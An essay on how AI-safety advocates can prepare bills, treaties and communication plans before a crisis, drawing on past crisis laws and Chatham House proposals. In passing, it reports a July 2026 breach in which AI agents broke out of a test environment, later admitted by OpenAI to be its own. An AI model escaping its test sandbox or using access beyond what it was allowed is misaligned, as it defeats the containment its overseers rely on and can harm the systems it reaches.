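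Preparing before a crisis saves more time on drafting than on bargaining. Lawyers can draft a bill and experts can argue over its definitions at any time, but party leaders have little reason to make painful concessions on a bill they don't expect to reach a vote.

### How much of past crisis laws existed beforehand

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the Substack writer gabsherm, argues that the content of a crisis law depends almost entirely on earlier proposals, relationships and trust. The history of four American laws supports a weaker version of this claim.

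| Law | Ready before the event | Settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act (2001) | Wider wiretap powers, which Congress had refused in 1996 | The full bill and its sunset clause |
| Bank rescue (2008) | A Treasury plan for buying bad assets from banks | The legal text, oversight and limits on executive pay |
| Oil Pollution Act (1990) | Bills on who pays for spills, going back to the mid-1970s | Double hulls and the treatment of state laws |
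| Cyber incident-reporting act (2022) | A commission's recommendation | The legal text and the 72-hour deadline |

The Patriot Act had the clearest forerunner. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the House passed a counter-terrorism bill on 2 August 1996 after protests from civil liberties groups led it to remove the wiretapping provisions. In a letter published by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, a coalition pointed out that Congress had rejected the same proposals in April. The coalition added that nobody had shown the powers would have prevented either of the two incidents that revived them, evidently the explosion of TWA Flight 800 and the Atlanta bombing.

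Five years later there was almost no resistance. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) describes how the Senate passed a first package of anti-terrorism measures two days after the September 11 attacks, with about 30 minutes of debate and one senator dissenting. Wong sees the Patriot Act itself as the work of the attorney general's staff, whereas gabsherm says that its core was surveillance proposals already waiting for political support. Both could be right, since officials can quickly assemble a bill from powers they have wanted for years. Congress still considered four versions before passing one, according to Congressional Digest's *The PATRIOT Act Revisited* (2004).

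The bank rescue is a less clear example of advance preparation than gabsherm suggests. The Treasury had a plan, which officials nicknamed "break the glass", by April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. But officials didn't write the bill until the days after the collapse. They sent Congress three pages, and Congress expanded them to well over a hundred. The plan mainly called for buying bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks of the bill's signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, which the plan had listed as an alternative. The preparation helped partly because officials had considered more than one remedy and the law let them switch.

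Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. One of the main obstacles was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, a dispute that also divides supporters of AI legislation today. The final act let states set stricter rules. A bill introduced eight days before the spill dealt with liability and compensation. Legislators added double hulls later, although President Carter had proposed double bottoms for new tankers in 1977. So most of the ideas were old, but Congress still needed 17 months after the spill to combine them.

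gabsherm credits the 2022 incident-reporting act to the Solarium commission's 80 or more recommendations. The commission published them nine months before the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered American agencies through a software update. Roughly 80% of the recommendations took effect over the following five years, a high rate, but the commission's members included sitting legislators, who could put its proposals into the annual defence bill. The recommendation on incident reporting also left the details open. In June 2021, a month after the Colonial Pipeline attack, senators circulated a draft that gave companies 24 hours to report an incident. Businesses objected, and the final law allowed 72 hours.

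gabsherm notes that in three of these cases (the Patriot Act, the bank rescue and the reporting act), the legislation came from relationships inside government. This suggests that a well-drafted bill published by an outside campaign group has little effect until an official or a committee adopts it.

Having a bill ready seems to make fast legislation possible without making it likely. The four cases above all succeeded, but finished proposals often fail. After the Sandy Hook shooting, supporters of an assault weapons ban updated the one Congress had passed in 1994 and let expire in 2004, but the new version failed in the Senate with 40 votes. After the July 2026 breach, California enacted two auditing bills that legislators had introduced the year before, but the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had also largely written before the breach, has not passed.

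### Chatham House's "off-the-shelf" agreements

International agreements need even more preparation, because dozens of governments have to agree on the same text. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that a crisis could lead to significant change in how countries govern AI if decision-makers are ready for it.

Its main proposal is a set of "off-the-shelf" agreements, meaning treaties and protocols that officials draft or negotiate in calm times and keep until there is political support for them. Chatham House sets three conditions for these agreements to work:

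- Governments settle the core in the first draft, including the scope, the main obligations and, in general terms, how to deal with countries that break the rules.
- The agreement consists of separate modules, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later.
- Existing bodies can monitor and enforce it, at least at first.

Governments could agree on a draft without promising to sign it. This would make early talks easier, because nobody would have to commit money or give up sovereignty yet. But it would also leave some of the hardest questions for the crisis itself, when negotiators have the least time. Questions like these, such as who can block a model and on what evidence, were still open when the Senate talks stalled.

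The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under the amendment, countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerant gases. Chatham House writes that a full American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they agreed relatively quickly once they were.

The Kigali Amendment supports drafting early, but it is weak evidence about crises, because no crisis prompted it. HFCs hardly affect the ozone layer, and governments wanted to limit them because they warm the climate. The United States, Canada and Mexico had made their proposal by 2010, about six years before the amendment was adopted. Diplomacy, including a 2013 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi, led to its adoption. The proposal probably survived that long because the Montreal Protocol's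 members met every year and could keep discussing it.

Chernobyl is a better test of whether preparation helps. The two nuclear conventions that followed took five months, while the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with a fast-track procedure, and negotiations on the law of the sea took nine years. The Option Space attributes the speed of the nuclear conventions largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The IAEA also had text on the subjects of both conventions, because in 1984 and 1985 it had issued voluntary guidelines on helping other countries after a nuclear accident and on warning them of radioactive releases.

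AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Chatham House thinks the international network of AI safety institutes is the most promising place to base a crisis team, because its members already test models together and have agreements with developers. The network could plausibly give technical advice. But the British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation, so the network would be weak at enforcement, and the third condition would be hard to meet.

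### What advocates can prepare

Advocates need draft legislation of more than one length. A one-page duty to preserve logs and model weights could become an amendment to a spending or defence bill, as incident reporting did in 2022. A longer bill could cover reporting and inspections, and advocates could save a full framework statute for a larger shock. Gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation and accurate enough to withstand expert criticism. For AI, each draft should also include a position on state laws and a fallback.

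The text then needs sponsors in both parties. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group founded in 2023, mainly worked to get legislation ready, discuss it with congressional offices and prepare for a crisis. It also asked Congress to act immediately, though it had little hope that Congress would. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest AI systems, with emergency powers to stop them.

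CAIP's leadership urged other advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. It thought they had been careless to rely on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, because an order from one party's president could turn the other party against the whole subject. Defenders of the order reply that it made safety testing a normal topic in Washington. Republican opposition to AI rules may also come as much from a general dislike of regulation as from the order. Still, advocates who accept a quick executive order after an incident risk having the next president cancel it, as President Trump cancelled Biden's.

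CAIP ran short of money and closed in 2025, before the Hugging Face breach. Its model bill is still available, but its relationships with congressional offices mostly left with its staff. A group that prepares for a crisis has to pay salaries until the crisis comes, and donors may see few results in the meantime.

Relationships with legislative staff take the longest to build. Gabsherm observes that members of Congress tend to trust close advisers before outside experts, and that groups that have spent years getting to know those advisers are usually heard first. But staff change jobs often. The person who received a brief last summer may already have left, and committee staffs will change in January 2027 when Democrats take over, so advocates will have to introduce themselves again.

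Advocates should also agree on who will speak after an incident and how they will explain it. In experiments in the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that television reports about individual cases led viewers to blame individuals for problems such as poverty, while reports about wider trends led them to blame society or government. After an AI incident, spokespeople could similarly present the cause as one careless company or as a weakness that all frontier developers share. Early explanations tend to last. Some advocates believe that the first two or three days of coverage fix the interpretation, though the exact number is doubtful.

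| When | What advocates would do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Explain what is known; ask officials to secure the evidence | A spokesperson, a contact list and a one-page text on evidence |
| First week | Brief committee staff; explain why some tempting remedies would fail | Staff who already trust them; notes on the likely bad remedies |
| First month | Get sponsors from both parties behind one bill | A draft that the main groups accept, with agreed fallback positions |

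Advocates can plan by picking the one to three crises that seem most likely, writing down specific tasks for each, and updating the list twice a year. Asking what they would wish they had already done shows them what to work on now. An advocate who wrote a plan like this for an event in early 2026 reports that some groups found the exercise very helpful when responding to the Hugging Face breach. This suggests that planning made the response easier for the people involved, but the evidence is weak because it is second-hand, its source promotes such planning, and no federal law followed.

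Rehearsal can expose gaps in a written plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organisation, in which a simulated committee of the president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Congressional staff could run a similar exercise with a draft bill to find out which clause they would dispute first.

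The last element is a trigger, a condition that starts the plan. Chatham House recommends that governments agree on "red lines", or unacceptable levels and types of risk, and that crossing one should activate a procedure such as compulsory threat reporting. It also recommends national emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with limits set by courts and strict transparency. A trigger saves time because nobody has to decide during a crisis whether it counts as an emergency. But a good trigger is hard to write. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, might have excluded the July breach.

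### Does preparing for a crisis mean waiting for one?

Some campaigners object that a crisis strategy encourages people to wait for a disaster instead of acting now, and that it is callous to hope for a disaster their work is supposed to prevent. They also argue that people will recognise a disaster as a warning about AI only if someone has already persuaded them that AI could cause it. Suppose an AI system managing intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals by different means. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

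Leicht adds that the useful shock may never come. Safeguards may stop amateurs from doing harm with AI, so that the first visible attack comes from a determined group and is already very large. Job losses may build up gradually as employers hire slightly fewer graduates each year, with no single event to report. He concludes that today's opportunity may be as good as any that follows.

Advocates have good reason not to wait for a crisis, but they can prepare for one by campaigning now, because most of the tasks are the same. A group that campaigns for a bill has to write it, find sponsors and meet staff, and that work remains useful if the bill fails. California's two auditing laws are an example, since their sponsors had been trying to pass them in an ordinary year.

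The two strategies conflict over what to ask for. Someone who expects a crisis may keep an ambitious proposal private to avoid looking extreme, while someone who doesn't will campaign for it openly to make it familiar. Kingdon's account somewhat favours openness, because proposals usually need years of criticism before officials take them seriously.

### Opponents and the wrong accident

AI companies are better prepared than their critics. Gabsherm counts hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending and more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, though many of the lobbyists presumably work on other subjects too. Anthropic had its own draft bill circulating in Congress by October. If safety advocates had no draft bill, legislators looking for one would probably start from a company's.

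But more drafts could make agreement harder, since Congress already had too many competing proposals in the summer of 2026. The most valuable preparation now may be for groups with drafts to settle their differences, even if each has to drop something it cares about.

A policy prepared in advance may also not suit the crisis that occurs. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line. France strengthened its border fortifications in response to German aggression in the 1930s, and in 1940 German forces went around them through the Ardennes. An AI policy drafted for an engineered pandemic might be of little use after a scandal over fake videos. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* warns that policies that are ready and seem easy are often adopted in the window after a crisis, whether or not they address its cause.

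Suppose someone releases an open model as good at hacking as Mythos, and thousands of inexperienced criminals use it to attack companies. The easiest response might be a law restricting open models, or only Chinese ones. That law could reduce ransomware attacks but do nothing about an American company's agents breaking out of a test.

Chatham House's modules are a partial answer. Advocates could include duties on evidence and reporting in every draft, since these suit any kind of incident, and add narrower rules only when the incident requires them. For example, a rule on isolating test computers would have addressed the July breach but wouldn't stop criminals using a released model.

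Leicht suggests two further precautions. One is a broad coalition that includes unions and critics of AI bias, so that frontier safety groups have allies if the first big scandal concerns jobs or deepfakes. The other is more capacity to work out quickly whether AI caused a harm. Even developers may find that hard. According to *Will there be warning shots?* from If Anyone Builds It, laboratories usually respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without establishing what went wrong.

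### Crisis laws can be poor laws

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2005 article that called parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance". She examined four rules, which required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, stopped auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audited, banned company loans to executives, and made chief executives certify the accounts. Most of the existing research she reviewed gave little reason to expect these rules to prevent fraud or improve performance.

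Romano's account of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is awkward for anyone who recommends preparation, because the measures she criticises had largely been prepared in advance. Reformers had promoted them for years, and after Enron and WorldCom they passed with little debate about whether they would have prevented either scandal. Romano's critics, including Robert Prentice and David Spence, replied that the research as a whole was much more favourable to the act. Even if they are right, Congress hardly examined that research before voting.

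The Patriot Act also passed in haste. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that leaders scheduled a vote before members could get copies of the bill, and that few politicians wanted to oppose a bill with that name. It concludes that Congress should reject giant packages of anti-terrorism measures and make smaller adjustments. Civil liberties groups had been fighting most of the Act's prepared proposals for years, but fewer legislators listened to their arguments during the crisis, though these were no weaker than before.

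A sunset clause is the usual compromise. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Memo to Interested Persons Outlining What Congress Should Do*, Edgar (2005) explains that Congress included one in the Patriot Act because members of both parties had reservations about its effect on civil liberties. The Department of Justice listed sixteen provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. By then agencies were used to the powers, and removing them would have looked like a risk.

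Early drafting gives critics more time only if they can see the draft. If Anthropic had published its confidential October draft in the spring, the arguments over its thresholds would have happened before anyone was in a hurry. Likewise, advocates who hide their own bill until a crisis to avoid opposition are doing what Romano and the Cato Institute complain about.

### The cost of false alarms

Advocates who treat every minor incident as the long-awaited crisis may be ignored when a serious one happens. Tornado warnings provide some evidence from another field. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries where forecasters had issued more false alarms. Legislators differ in many ways from people facing a storm, but both have to decide whether to take a warning seriously.

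A simple calculation shows when to launch a full campaign. Let p be the chance that an incident really will open a policy window, B the benefit of acting at once if it does, and C the credibility lost if it doesn't. Launching is worthwhile when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss:

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(B + C)

If missing a window does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, advocates should launch whenever the probability of a window, p, is above one in eleven, or about 9%. At that threshold, ten out of eleven launches would be false alarms. After the third or fourth false alarm, each one would probably do more harm than the last, and officials would be slower to return calls even when p was high. The formula treats both harms, B and C, as fixed, so advocates who expect a long series of incidents would launch too often if they followed it.

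Groups may instead act too late, because nobody wants to be embarrassed by declaring an emergency over a minor bug. Waiting until the news is unmistakable could use up a week of the window. Agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response helps a little, because the decision then follows a rule and no one person has to take the blame.

Advocates can also time each step by how much it risks their credibility. Updating a draft, phoning a committee lawyer or asking a company to keep its logs risks very little, so they can take those steps after any incident that looks unusual. A public call for emergency legislation should wait until the basic facts are clear, including whether an AI system was responsible. In July 2026, that would have meant making the phone calls on the 16th, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and publicly calling for legislation several days later, when OpenAI admitted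 that the agents were its own.
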